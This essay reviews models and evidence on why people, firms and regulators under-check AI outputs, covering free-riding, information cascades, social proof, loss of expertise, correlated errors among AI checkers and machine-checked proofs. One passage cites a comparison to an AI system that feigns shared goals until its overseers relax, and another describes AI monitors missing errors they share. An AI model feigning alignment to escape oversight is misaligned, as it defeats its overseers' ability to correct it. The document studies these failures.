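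In this model, as in the one by Han and colleagues, a check always reveals what the other side did. If a check instead missed an unsafe product half the time, and tit-for-tat users returned whenever it found nothing wrong, they would use an unsafe product in an average of 5.5 rounds out of ten, up from one. If everyone else never checked, the share of tit-for-tat users needed to keep developers building safe products would rise from 11% to 23%. Users would also have less reason to play tit-for-tat, since checking would prevent only half as much harm.

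Correia da Fonseca and colleagues build errors into a related model, in which users can pay for media reports on whether a developer is safe. If reports are correct with probability *q*, a safe developer sells to a share *q* of the users who follow them, and an unsafe one to a share 1 − *q*. When all users follow the reports, safety pays if

(2*q* − 1) × revenue per user > cost of safety.

If revenue is 0.4 and safety costs 0.1, the reports have to be right more than 62.5% of the time. If safety costs 0.2, they have to be right more than 75% of the time. Reports that are far from perfect can therefore still discipline developers, unless they are too noisy or too expensive.

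The model produces the same cycle of free-riding. Users who follow good reports make safety profitable, users who adopt everything then take over, unsafe developers exploit them, and the reports become valuable again. Whether the cycle continues can depend on the starting point. In one pair of runs, the populations kept cycling when 50% of developers started out safe, but ended with unsafe products and no users when 45% did. Across more than a million starting points, 38.6% led to that collapse. Smaller simulated populations could recover from it because some users and developers kept trying other strategies at random.

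Developers can also influence how reliable users' checks are. Hila argues that as more people use AI, firms have an incentive to invest in signs of trustworthiness rather than in information that users can verify. If firms do this successfully, a user may check often and still learn little. Fluent, confident answers can hide errors, and users who know little about AI are most at risk.

### When developers can adapt to each user

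Because developers meet users at random, they have to offer everyone the same product, which protects users who never check. Suppose a developer could tell its customers apart, for instance because large companies demand audits and individual subscribers don't. It could then earn 3.5 by giving a safe product to those who check and 3.9 by giving an unsafe one to the rest. Users who don't check could no longer free-ride on those who do.

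The model also leaves out developers who make safe products until users trust them and then switch to unsafe ones, although this was the main danger in the earlier work. Under the same payoffs, a developer who switches after three safe rounds earns 3.78 per round from users who never check and 2.40 from trusting users. Staying safe earns 3.5 from both. If all other users never check, switching earns more than staying safe when fewer than about 20% of users are trusting, whereas being unsafe from the start does so only when fewer than 11% are. Perret and colleagues compare the switching strategy to an AI system that appears to share human goals until its developers relax their oversight.

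Real users also choose among developers, compare products and read reviews. A developer could lose many customers over a single bad review, so fewer people might need to check. But each user would then have even less reason to check. Bashir and colleagues list competition between developers and differences between users as topics for future work.

### When somebody has to enforce the penalty

In the model, regulation is a fixed penalty that developers pay whenever someone uses an unsafe product, even if that person never checks it. This effectively assumes that the regulator detects every unsafe use. If it caught only one in ten, the penalty would have to exceed 5, rather than 0.5, to keep developers building safe products without any checking by users.

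Regulators may also prefer not to enforce the rules. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) models users, developers and regulators who all adapt their behavior. Regulators receive funding when people use AI, and enforcement costs them money. In the basic version of the model, a regulator always does better by not enforcing the rules, however severe the punishment for developers, because its funding is the same either way.

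Paying regulators for each unsafe developer they catch recreates the verifier's dilemma, because the payment rewards enforcement only while some developers are unsafe.

A different solution is for users to avoid AI when its regulator has a bad reputation. A regulator that doesn't enforce the rules then loses its funding, so it can benefit from enforcing them even when every developer is safe. Alalawi and colleagues find that this leads to effective regulation and safe products if enforcement isn't too expensive. But users in their model learn a regulator's reputation without any effort. If finding out took effort, each user would have a reason to leave that check to others as well.

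## When people copy how others use AI

In Bashir and colleagues' model, users copied whichever strategy earned the most. People at work seldom know what their colleagues' habits earn them, but they can often see what their colleagues do. They may copy a colleague who seems knowledgeable, or do the same as everyone else because it feels normal. Either can lead them to stop checking AI outputs.

### Following a colleague's judgement

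*A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) describes 100 people who choose in turn between two restaurants. Before any hints, restaurant A has a 51% chance of being the better one. Each person also has a private hint, and all the hints are equally reliable. Ninety-nine of them favour B, but the person whose hint favours A chooses first and goes to A. The second person's hint cancels out the first person's, so the second person relies on the initial odds and also goes to A. That choice reveals nothing about the second person's hint, so the third person is in the same position. All 100 end up at A, although their hints together make it practically certain that B is better.

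Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) call this an *information cascade* in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*. In a cascade, a person does best to ignore their own information and follow the people who went before.

Their main example is easy to apply to AI. Suppose analysts decide one after another whether to use an AI-generated sales estimate, which is as likely to be wrong as right. Each makes a quick check that is right 70% of the time. Each can see whether earlier analysts used the estimate, but not what their checks showed.

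The first analyst follows her own check. If the second analyst's check supports her choice, he does the same. If it doesn't, the evidence is evenly balanced and he tosses a coin. When both have used the estimate, the third analyst should use it even if her own check indicates it is wrong, because the estimate still has a 57% chance of being right. Later analysts then can't infer the result of her check from her choice, so they all use the estimate too.

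The formulas in the 1992 paper give a 79% chance that a cascade has begun after two analysts, and a 24.7% chance that the analysts eventually settle on the wrong choice. Later analysts would almost always be right if they could see earlier analysts' verdicts as well as their choices.

So far, checking has taken no effort. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the research since then, shows that matters get worse if checking takes even a little effort. The second analyst knows that the first is right 70% of the time. A check that agreed with her wouldn't change his choice, and one that disagreed would leave him with even odds, so he could just as well follow her anyway. He gains nothing by checking, so he doesn't. Nobody after the first analyst checks, and 30% of the time they are all wrong together.

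With 100 analysts, this is clearly under-checking. If three of them checked and announced their verdicts, the majority verdict would be right 78.4% of the time. The two extra checks would raise the expected number of correct choices from 70 to about 78, but the analysts who made them would get almost none of the benefit.

Copying can even make decisions worse than if colleagues had no contact. Suppose the second analyst gets a secondhand account of what the first one did, and the account is wrong 10% of the time. He is right 66% of the time if he copies and 70% if he checks for himself. He still prefers to copy if the effort of checking outweighs 4% of the value of a correct choice.

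Laboratory experiments suggest that people copy less than this theory implies. When information costs a little, only the first player should buy any, but *Limited depth of reasoning and failure of cascade formation in the laboratory* (Kübler and Weizsäcker, 2004) found that participants bought too much. *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker, 2010) combined 13 experiments and found that the average participant went against their own information only when the odds that it was wrong exceeded 2 to 1. The third analyst faces odds of only 1.3 to 1, so a typical participant in her place would have trusted her own check. A 2013 comment on Weizsäcker's paper by Ziegelmeyer and colleagues confirmed that participants departed from the rational rule, but by less than he had found.

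Cascades are also fragile because they rest on one or two people's information. A public announcement no more reliable than a single check can break one. Bikhchandani and colleagues (1992) contrast this fragility with conformity that comes from a wish to fit in, which grows stronger the longer it lasts.

### A model in which users accept, verify or work alone

Biswas simulates a population in which fitting in matters. In most runs, 400 users each face 100 tasks in a row. A user can solve each task alone, accept the AI's answer unchecked, or use the AI and check its answer. A correct answer scores 1, a partly correct one 0.5 and a wrong one 0. A task that is harder for the AI is also harder for the user and takes more effort to check.

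A user who verifies may complete a partly correct answer, or may discover that an answer is wrong and solve the task without the AI. Compared with accepting the answer, verifying therefore gains the user

½ × *p* × *m* + *w* × *d* × *h* − *c*,

where *p* and *w* are the chances, as the user sees them, that the answer is partly correct or wrong. A check completes a partly correct answer with probability *m* and detects a wrong one with probability *d*. The user then solves the task with probability *h*, and *c* is the cost of the check.

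If a user thinks that 20% of answers are partly correct and 30% are wrong, and *m*, *d* and *h* are all one half for that user, a check is worth 0.05 + 0.075 = 0.125. On a task with a difficulty of 0.75, the model deducts 0.15 for checking under its default settings, so accepting the answer unchecked is better by 0.025.

The better an option is, the more often users choose it, though they don't always choose the best one. A parameter called *decisiveness* controls how strongly they favour better options. At the default value of 10, a user picks an option that is better by 0.1 about 2.7 times as often as the alternative. The user in the example verifies 44% of the AI answers they use.

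Users also learn how good the AI is. Each user in effect keeps a running tally of correct, partly correct and wrong answers. Verifying an answer adds its true category to the tally. Accepting an answer unchecked adds less weight, and the user tends to rate the answer as better than it was. For example, a tally of 6 correct, 2 partly correct and 2 wrong gives an expected score of 0.70. If a verified answer counts as 1, finding a wrong answer lowers the score to 0.64. If an unchecked answer counts as half and the user mistakes the wrong answer for a partly correct one, the score falls only to 0.69.

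People who check less therefore tend to think better of a poor AI system, which gives them less reason to check. The effect was modest in the simulation. Users' average expectation of a poor system ended at 0.534 when they didn't see its errors and at 0.497 when verification revealed them.

Before users influence one another, task difficulty and AI quality largely determine how well they do. Biswas's overreliance score, which measures how much error users accept unchecked, rose from about 0.02 on the easiest tasks to 0.38 on the hardest when the AI was poor. With good AI, it reached only 0.16 on the hardest tasks. But users' regret, or missed benefit, was highest with good AI on hard tasks, where they almost always turned to the AI even when they would have done better on their own.

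### Learning from colleagues' results

Biswas then connects the users in a network, so that they also learn how the AI performed for their neighbours. With poor AI and hard tasks, the overreliance score stayed between 0.30 and 0.31, whether connections were spread evenly or concentrated on a few users, and whether or not users double-counted a report that reached them by two routes. Sharing results made users agree more about how good the AI was, but did not change their average trust in it.

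This is because everyone's results come from the same AI system and the same kinds of task. A neighbour's results are as likely to be unusually good as unusually bad, so they pull extreme opinions towards the middle. If one person puts the AI's expected score at 0.3 and another at 0.7, and each moves a quarter of the way towards the other, they end up at 0.4 and 0.6, and the average stays at 0.5.

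This argument fails if people pass on opinions instead of results and some people have more influence than others. If the more trusting of the two ignores the other, that person stays at 0.7 while the other ends up at 0.4, and the average rises to 0.55. In the simulation, well-connected users who started out sceptical lowered the population's average expectation from 0.530 to 0.455 and its overreliance score from 0.299 to 0.272. Well-connected enthusiasts raised the average expectation to 0.549, which had less effect on behaviour. When users shared results instead of opinions, even extremely trusting people at the centre of the network had little effect.

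Sharing results could also mislead people who use AI for different tasks. A lawyer who hears that an AI system is excellent at drafting emails may trust it too much with case law.

### When unchecked use looks normal

Seeing what colleagues do has a different effect from seeing their results. Biswas models *social proof*, the pull towards a behaviour that comes from seeing others do it, by giving users a bonus for accepting an answer. The bonus is the share of a user's neighbours who accepted answers unchecked in the last round, multiplied by a strength *s*. It doesn't depend on whether those answers were good.

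The user in the earlier example, who verifies 44% of AI answers, would verify only 15% if *s* is 0.3 and half the neighbours accept answers unchecked. If all the neighbours do, the rate falls to 4%, or to 0.2% if *s* is 0.6. Each person who stops checking also makes others less likely to check.

In the simulation with poor AI and hard tasks, raising *s* from 0 to 0.6 reduced verification from 29% of tasks to 0.2% and increased the overreliance score from 0.30 to 0.52, although the AI's quality and the users' ability stayed the same. The shape of the network again made no difference.

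Much of this depends on the assumption that users are more inclined to copy colleagues who use AI without checking it than colleagues who check. That may be realistic where people talk about how fast they work and nobody mentions checking. But unchecked use can be just as hard to see as checking, as with the analyst's memo.

### Gradual erosion or sudden collapse

Social pressure of this kind can in principle make a group collapse suddenly. Biswas shows this with a simplified equation based on work by the economists William Brock and Steven Durlauf. Users either accept answers unchecked or take care, and taking care has an advantage *c* before any social pull. (This *c* is no longer the cost of a check, which is only one of the things that determine it.) If *u* is the share of users who don't check and *θ* is their decisiveness, the group is in equilibrium when

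*u* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*θ*(*su* − *c*))).

When the two options are equally attractive, one more percentage point of unchecked use among colleagues raises a user's chance of not checking by *θs*/4 points. If *θs* is less than 4, each rise leads to a smaller one and the effect fades. If it is more than 4, a rise can lead to a larger one, and the group may have two stable states.

With a decisiveness of 10 and social proof of 0.6, *θs* is 6, which is above the threshold. But two stable states exist only if *c* is between about 0.26 and 0.34.

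| Advantage of taking care | Share of users who don't check, in a stable state |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 98% |
| 0.3 | 7% or 93% |
| 0.4 | 2% |

At an advantage of 0.3, a group where few people skip checks stays careful unless something pushes the share who skip above half. If the advantage then falls below 0.26, perhaps because people become busier, the careful state disappears and the share who skip checks jumps from about 21% to 96%. Raising the advantage back to 0.3 wouldn't bring checking back, because the careless state is also stable there. The advantage would have to rise above 0.34.

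The full simulation showed no such jump. Verification fell smoothly as social proof increased, and populations that began with high trust in the AI ended up in the same state as those that began with low trust. This held even when Biswas tripled the decisiveness to 30.

The equation gives everyone the same fixed advantage from taking care, whereas the simulated users differ in skill and trust, and face tasks of varying difficulty. For example, the effort of a check differs by 0.08 between tasks with difficulties of 0.5 and 0.9, which is about the width of the range in which two stable states exist. Some users are ready to give up checking while others are still well inside the careful range, so they stop at different times and total checking declines gradually. Random variation in a finite population smooths the decline further.

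Biswas therefore expects checking in real workplaces to erode slowly. That would be less dramatic than a collapse, but harder to notice.

### Three ways to restore checking

Biswas also tested three interventions in a population with poor AI, hard tasks and a social proof strength of 0.3. At that strength, *θs* is only 3, so the simplified equation has a single stable state.

| | Tasks verified | Regret |
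|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 4% | 0.22 |
| Users see colleagues' checks | 100% | 0.07 |
| Social proof reduced to 60% of its strength | 17% | 0.20 |
| Cost of a check reduced by three quarters | 12% | 0.24 |

Showing users their colleagues' checks worked best because each visible check made checking more attractive to others, reversing the process that had spread unchecked use. Biswas concludes that changing what users see their colleagues do works better than making checks easier, which doesn't stop users from wanting to copy colleagues who skip them.

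However, the interventions differed in strength. On an average task in these runs, making checks easier saved a user about 0.11, much less than the social pull of up to 0.3 towards accepting the answer. Reducing social proof to 60% removed at most 0.12 of that pull, and its results were only slightly better. Visible checking added up to 1.0 to the appeal of verifying, over three times the maximum pull towards accepting.

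Suppose that 60% of a user's neighbours accept answers unchecked and 30% verify them. If unchecked use has a strength of 0.3, the pull towards accepting is 0.3 × 0.6, or 0.18. Visible checks at full strength exert an opposing pull of 0.30, so more people start to check and the pull towards checking grows. If checks had the same strength as unchecked use, their pull would be 0.09, and the pull towards accepting would still be stronger. Biswas likewise found that weaker versions of visible checking gave only a partial recovery. A firm can display its employees' checks but can't choose how much employees care about them, so its results may be nothing like those in the table.

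Regret rose from 0.22 to 0.24 when checking became easier, but part of that rise could come from how regret is defined. Regret measures how far a user's choice falls short of the best one available, and easier checking makes verifying a better choice than it was before. Users who still don't verify therefore miss a larger benefit, even if they are no worse off.

In another test, Biswas varied the model's parameters one at a time from many starting points and measured how much the results changed. When the AI was poor and the tasks were hard, the cost of checking affected both overreliance and regret more than any other parameter. So although the simulations support the claim that a small reduction in this cost can't overcome a strong social pull, they don't show that the cost is unimportant.

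### Evidence that people copy one another's use of AI

Biswas didn't fit the model to data and presents its results as qualitative predictions. The most important unknown is *s*, the strength of social proof. Measuring it would require records of how often people verify AI outputs and how that changes with what they see their colleagues do.

Most existing evidence is about whether people use AI, not whether they check its output. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) followed software engineers at Microsoft as a new AI coding tool became available. It compared engineers by what share of the people under the same manager's manager had used the tool in the previous two weeks. Where more than a quarter had, an engineer's odds of trying it that week were 216% higher (about three times as high) than where nobody had. If an engineer's own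 manager used it, the odds were 82% higher.

These comparisons allow for differences between weeks and between large divisions of the company. But the researchers didn't assign colleagues at random, and people who share a senior manager may take up a tool together because it suits their project or because the manager recommends it. Colleagues' use was more weakly associated with whether engineers kept using the tool than with whether they first tried it. Engineers who tried the tool because their colleagues did may still have checked everything it produced.

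People may follow colleagues partly because they expect to regret a failure less if they did what everyone else does. Kornowicz, Pape and Thommes (2025), in *Would I regret being different?*, asked participants to imagine being a new consultant choosing between an AI tool and a senior analyst for help with a report. Participants read which of the two their colleagues or manager normally used, which one they themselves had chosen, and that the client was unhappy with the result. They reported more regret when their choice had gone against the norm. Choosing AI also increased regret on average, but less so when using AI was the norm. Whether the norm came from colleagues or the manager made no significant difference.

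If the same holds for checking, a person feels less bad about missing an error when their colleagues don't check either. The person's private loss from an error is then smaller, so checking is worthwhile less often under the rule for one person, but the client loses just as much. Kornowicz and colleagues didn't test this, and their participants imagined a decision they hadn't made themselves.

### How copying differs from free-riding

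If people copy how their colleagues use AI, each colleague who checks its outputs should make others more likely to check too, which makes checks strategic complements. Free-riding makes them substitutes, because people who see a colleague check should be less likely to check themselves.

Information cascades also involve copying, but in this respect they are like free-riding. The analysts who follow the first one without checking do so because they believe she checked, which Bikhchandani and colleagues describe as free-riding in investigation. If they learned that she had used the estimate without checking it, they would have a reason to check it themselves. Someone influenced by social proof would take the same news as a sign that not checking is normal.

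| What a user learns | Response of a free-rider | Response under social proof |
|---|---|---|
| A colleague has checked this output | Checks less | Checks more |
| A colleague has used this output without checking it | Checks more | Checks less |
| Colleagues usually check their own, separate outputs | No change | Checks more |

The same person can have reasons both to free-ride and to copy. In the earlier example of the analyst and the manager, a check cost $5 and was worth $8 to each of them if the other hadn't checked, but $1.60 if the other had. Suppose each also places a dollar value on doing the same as the other. If that value is below $3, they free-ride, and each checks only when the other doesn't. If it is above $3.40, they copy each other, and either both check or neither does. Between $3 and $3.40, neither ever checks, because doing the same as the other is worth more than the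 $3 gained by checking alone but less than the $3.40 lost on a second check.

The balance between free-riding and copying probably depends on how people share the work. Those who use the same output have reason to free-ride, while those who use AI for separate tasks can't rely on one another's checks but may still copy one another's habits. The balance also depends on what people can see, because social proof and Hila's delegation lock-in both require some sign of what others do, while free-riding requires only a belief that somebody else will check.

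Experiments on how people behave when others are present can help separate the two forces, but only if they record what participants believe about the others' checks. The distinction also matters for software design. A label showing that a colleague has already checked a shared document may lead the next reader not to check it again. A display of how often colleagues check their own documents gives the reader no one else's check to rely on, and may lead them to check more.

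## Models of a whole economy that loses its capacity to check

In the examples so far, anyone could check an output at a known cost. But checking a contract or a diagnosis requires knowledge of the subject, and most experts gained theirs partly by doing work that AI can now do. Some economists have modelled what happens if AI makes output cheap while people who can judge it become scarce.

### When automation gets cheaper and checking doesn't

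In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu compare two costs for every task in an economy. The cost to automate a task falls as computing power grows. The cost to verify the result is

*w* × *t* / *S*,

where *w* is an expert's wage, *S* is the stock of human experience, and *t* is the *feedback latency*, the time it takes for an error to show itself. Some mistakes in code show up within milliseconds. A bad investment may take years to come to light, and whoever approved it is responsible for it all that time. Experience lowers the cost because an expert can often foresee a bad outcome without waiting for it.

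A firm automates a task if AI costs less than the wage, and verifies the result if that costs less than *B*, the most it is willing to spend on verification. It therefore uses unverified output when

cost to automate < *w* and cost to verify ≥ *B*.

Catalini and colleagues call this the *runaway risk zone*. Strictly speaking, their condition should also require that the firm expects to lose less from errors than it saves on wages.

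Suppose a firm can pay a person $100 to do a task without error, or pay $5 for AI to do it with a 2% error rate. An expert can check the AI's output for $40 and catches every error. An uncaught error costs $5,000, of which the firm bears $500.

| | Expected cost to the firm | Expected cost to everyone, including the firm |
|---|---|---|
| A person does the task | $100 | $100 |
| AI does it and an expert checks | $45 | $45 |
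| AI does it and nobody checks | $15 | $105 |

The firm expects to lose $10 without a check, so it will pay at most $10 for one, and it doesn't check. Over a thousand tasks this saves it $30,000 and costs other people $90,000. Everyone together would be better off if the firm had never used AI, and better still if it used AI and checked.

This is the same gap between the private and social thresholds, but here the number of tasks in it can grow. Suppose AI can do 40% of all tasks cheaply, and firms can afford to verify half of any group of tasks. AI then does 20% of tasks with verification and 20% without. If computing power doubles, AI can do 80% of tasks. If human experience halves at the same time, checking costs twice as much, and firms can afford to verify perhaps only a quarter. AI now does 20% of tasks with verification and 60% without, so none of the added output is verified.

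Catalini and colleagues warn that this could lead to a *hollow economy*, in which measured output grows rapidly but much of it is useless or harmful. Their conclusion depends on the harsh assumption that unverified AI work adds nothing to useful production, whereas in the example above 98% of the unverified outputs were correct. They also assume that AI systems drift away from what people want when people can't check them, which can happen through training but not in a finished tool.

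Firms can also free-ride on one another. A firm that verifies its AI's work produces tools, precedents and safety knowledge that its competitors can use. Suppose a testing tool would cost $30,000 to build and would save ten firms $10,000 each. The firms would save $100,000 in total, but none would build the tool alone because it would cost more than that firm would save.

### Fewer juniors, and experts who train their replacements

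An economy can run short of checkers even if every firm makes sensible decisions about training. Suppose training a junior costs a firm $30,000 more than giving the work to AI, and an experienced checker is later worth $50,000 more to an employer than their pay. If half of all juniors leave for other firms once trained, the firm expects to get back only $25,000. It therefore uses AI, although training the junior would have left employers together $20,000 better off.

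Catalini and colleagues call the result the *missing junior loop*. In the simplest version of their model, experience grows with practice and fades at a constant rate. Suppose it fades by 5% a year, and firms halve the practice that had kept it steady. After ten years, experience has fallen by only about 20% and a check costs only 24% more, but eventually experience halves and the cost of a check doubles. Firms would therefore see the savings from cutting practice long before they noticed the shortage of experience.

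People can also practise on simulated tasks, which AI could help create. Catalini and colleagues regard this as the main way to replace lost practice, but they note that if a simulation can reproduce a task perfectly, AI can probably do the task as well.

The model assumes that automation reduces practice, without explaining why, and the loss of experience follows arithmetically. The effect on the cost of checking also depends on wages. In an extension, experts' wages rise faster than their experience. For example, if doubling an expert's experience triples the wage, a check becomes 50% more expensive. Taken literally, this version reverses the main result, because a loss of experience would make checks cheaper.

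Some evidence suggests that firms are employing fewer juniors. Murray, in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs*, cites research in which employment among younger workers in jobs exposed to AI fell by around 16%. This fits the first step of the argument, but doesn't show that later generations will be worse at checking.

Experienced workers face a different problem, which Catalini and colleagues call the *codifier's curse*. When a lawyer corrects an AI-written contract, the corrections can become training data that help AI do the lawyer's job. Suppose each of 100 experts can earn $20,000 by correcting AI output, but each expert's corrections lower the future earnings of all 100, including their own, by $500 apiece. Whatever the others do, an expert gains $19,500 by taking the work. But if all 100 take it, each earns $20,000 and loses $50,000. This is a prisoner's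 dilemma, and refusing the work only leaves the fee to someone else.

Customers gain from cheaper services, so the experts' loss isn't necessarily a loss for society. Catalini and colleagues point out that records of past errors and corrections can also help people find mistakes sooner. The curse makes under-checking worse only if the data expand what AI can do faster than they expand what people can check.

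### When people stop adding to shared knowledge

Reliance on AI might also reduce a community's shared knowledge. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, model people who choose how much effort to put into learning. They don't model checking specifically, but working through an AI's answer to see whether it is right takes this kind of effort.

Good decisions in the model require both *general knowledge*, such as how a disease works, and *context-specific knowledge*, such as one patient's symptoms. Knowing the symptoms is useless to a doctor who doesn't understand the disease. The same effort produces both kinds of knowledge. A software engineer who tracks down a rare bug benefits mainly from getting the system working again, but posting an explanation on Stack Overflow, a public Q&A site for programmers, can help many others. Each person's contribution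 to general knowledge is an externality, so people ignore it when deciding how hard to work.

AI gives people advice specific to their situation, so they have less reason to learn. General knowledge then declines, because it goes out of date unless people renew it. Suppose a community starts with 5 units of general knowledge, each generation adds 5, and changes in the world then reduce the total from 10 to 5. If people rely on AI and add only 3, the model's formula leaves the next generation with 4.4 units. If every generation went on adding 3, the stock would settle at about 4.2. But people with less general knowledge gain less from learning about their own case, so they may add even less and the stock may keep falling.

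How far general knowledge falls depends on how strongly effort responds to its reward. If a 1% fall in the reward reduces effort by less than 4%, the community always returns to a single positive level of general knowledge, though better AI lowers that level. If the same fall reduces effort by more than 4%, general knowledge can disappear, which Acemoglu and colleagues call *knowledge collapse*.

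The threshold is 4 because, when very little knowledge is left, halving the stock reduces the effort needed to maintain it to a quarter. With a responsiveness of 2, people halve their effort, which is more than enough to let the stock recover. With a responsiveness of 6, they cut their effort to an eighth, and the stock shrinks further.

When responsiveness is above 4 and AI is not too accurate, a community can keep a high level of knowledge if it starts with enough. Otherwise, its knowledge falls towards zero. Once AI passes a certain accuracy, knowledge collapses in every community, however much it starts with. Under a technical condition, long-run welfare is highest at some limited level of AI accuracy, because beyond that point the loss of general knowledge outweighs the benefit of better advice. In very large communities, this best level is at least 80% of the accuracy that causes collapse,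 so a regulator aiming for it would have little room for error.

Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, object that nobody has measured the responsiveness of effort to reward, on which the collapse depends. At a value of 4, a 10% fall in the reward reduces effort by about a third. That may be realistic for hobbyists who answer questions online, but people whose profession requires them to train are less free to stop learning. The Stone Center's summary of the model, *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge* (2026), gives such professions as a case in which AI erodes collective knowledge without eliminating it.

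AI may also add to general knowledge. In an extension that allows for this, Acemoglu and colleagues find that knowledge no longer falls to zero, though more accurate advice still reduces it. They accept that AI can make real discoveries where a machine can check the results, as in mathematics. In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that each generation in the model makes its decisions alone, and argues that the results about stability would change if generations overlapped, as they do in life.

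The best evidence for the mechanism comes from Stack Overflow. Kallel and El Louadi cite research by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, who found that the number of questions fell by about a quarter, relative to comparable sites, in the six months after ChatGPT appeared. Fewer people were reasoning in public, as the model predicts. But this doesn't show that programmers collectively know less, because some of that reasoning may have moved to private chats and company wikis, and programmers may have used the time they saved to solve harder problems.

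Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) find in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* that AI systems trained on local or topic-specific data reliably improve learning, but that replacing them with one global system makes people worse informed about at least one topic.

### When AI checks AI

If experts are scarce, a firm can ask another AI system to check the output. This becomes very cheap as computing power grows, but the check misses any error that both systems make. Catalini and colleagues argue that similar systems have the same blind spots, so the share of output that appears verified can rise while its quality falls. Sagan described the same common-mode error among guards. Catalini and colleagues assume that it is large but do not measure it.

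Recent tests suggest that shared errors are common. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) reports a multiple-choice test in which models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. But adding models to a vote doesn't help when most of them make the same mistake, and a majority vote of 15 models was right on only 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%.

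The 87% figure counts only cases in which both models are wrong, so it doesn't mean that an AI checker misses 87% of errors. Suppose the firm whose AI gets 20 tasks in a thousand wrong has a second model do the same tasks and investigates whenever the two disagree. The second model also gets 20 wrong. If the models fail independently, the second is wrong on only 2% of the first one's errors, and fewer than 2% of errors pass the check. If the second is instead wrong on 12 of the same 20 tasks and gives the same wrong answer on 87% of those 12, about 10 of the 20 errors pass, or 52%.

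*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) defines a measure that captures both parts of the problem. It divides the number of cases where both models give the same wrong answer by the number where at least one is wrong. In the example, this is about 37% for the models with shared errors and under 1% for the independent ones.

This difference can determine whether an expert is still worth hiring. Without any check, errors cost society $100 per task. A second model costs very little and misses 52% of the errors, which reduces the loss to $52. The expert's $40 check would still be worthwhile for society, but anyone who believed the models failed independently would put the remaining loss at less than $2 and dismiss the expert.

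Choosing better models may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models and found that more accurate ones tended to share more of their errors. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. A model's confidence doesn't reliably show whether its answer is right, either. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right* (2026), GPT-4.1 and several Claude models were often confident in the wrong answers they shared on a test of difficult science questions. However, that comparison covered only 46 questions, and some shared "errors" could come from flaws in the questions.

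Multiple-choice tests may also exaggerate the problem, because a model that answers them from memory will repeat a common misconception. A checker can catch such errors if it has evidence that the first model didn't use, which it might get by looking up a case in a legal database or running the code it is checking.

### Proofs that a machine can check

A mathematical proof removes the problem of shared errors, because a simple program can check every step without relying on an AI system's judgement. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) argues that this makes proofs an ideal task for language models. If a model writes nonsense, the checker rejects it and the model has to try again. A person has to trust the small checker, but not the model that wrote the proof.

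Such proofs used to require years of expert work, which made them impractical for most software, but that has changed. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Anthropic's model Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries* (2026) reports that the proofs run to 180 million lines, which is more than any team of people could have read, though no team needed to read them all.

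The libraries already had automated tests that tried many inputs to find crashes. Claude turned these tests into mathematical statements and proved that the code would not fail under stated conditions. According to RBC-Ukraine's news report on the project, *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, a separate program called Rocq checked the proofs. The work exposed bugs that ordinary testing had missed for years. One of them appeared only when an image decoder received about 64 megabytes of data and had more than two gigabytes of memory available.

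These results contradict the claim that checking can't keep pace with AI, at least for this kind of output. But they fit the formula for the cost of verification, since a proof can reveal in advance an error that might otherwise stay hidden for years. Catalini and colleagues themselves list mathematical proofs as easy to verify. They would be mistaken to treat the human bottleneck as equally tight everywhere.

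A proof covers only the properties it states. RBC-Ukraine reports that the guarantees apply to particular inputs and assumptions, and to single-threaded programs (which do one thing at a time) for one type of processor in a simplified model of Linux. A program could have every proven property and still do the wrong thing for its users. Somebody has to decide which properties matter and check that the mathematical statement expresses them correctly.

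| AI output | What a machine can check | What a person still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proof | Whether each step follows from the previous ones | Whether the theorem says what its author meant |
| Software | Whether the code has a stated property | Whether that property is enough, and whether the assumptions hold in practice |
| Legal brief | Whether a cited case exists and contains a quotation | Whether the case supports the argument |
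| Summary of company accounts | Whether the figures match the accounts | Whether the summary leaves out something important |
| Business strategy | Whether the calculations are correct | Whether the plan is likely to work |

The checks in the last three rows are searches and comparisons, so they don't prove that the whole output is correct. They could have caught the invented cases in the California brief, but not a misleading use of a real case.

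A computer can check an AI's entire output when that output is a formal proof. In Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), Claude worked largely on its own and produced a complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days. It wrote 13 million lines and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. Andrew Wiles's first proof, published in 1995, was 129 pages long and took mathematicians months to verify.

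Machine checking can also bring private and social incentives closer together. The firm in the earlier example wouldn't pay an expert $40 to check each task, because it stood to lose only $10. If it could instead pay an expert $4,000 once to write a precise specification for a thousand tasks, and machines could do the checking for almost nothing, each check would cost about $4. The firm would then check for its own benefit, even though most of the gain would go to others. But writing a good specification also takes experience, so a firm that has stopped training juniors may have nobody who can do it.

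## Experiments on shared checking and inspection

The models so far rest on assumptions about what people do when somebody else could do the checking. Psychologists have tested some of these assumptions, usually with control panels, circuit boards or medicines rather than AI-written text. They call it *social loafing* when people put less effort into a shared task than into the same task alone. Free-riding is one possible cause, but people may also loaf because they feel safer with others, so an experiment can show that people loaf without showing why.

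### Two people monitoring one machine

In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016) had 36 people, nearly all students, run a simulated chemical plant control room for 48 minutes. They ordered supplies, changed the coolant and monitored an automated system that reported on the state of reaction chambers. They could check each of its 144 reports by opening two readings, such as temperature and pressure. The researchers randomly assigned participants either to do everything alone or to share the monitoring with a partner at the next desk. Partners knew that a mistake caught by one of them would count for both.

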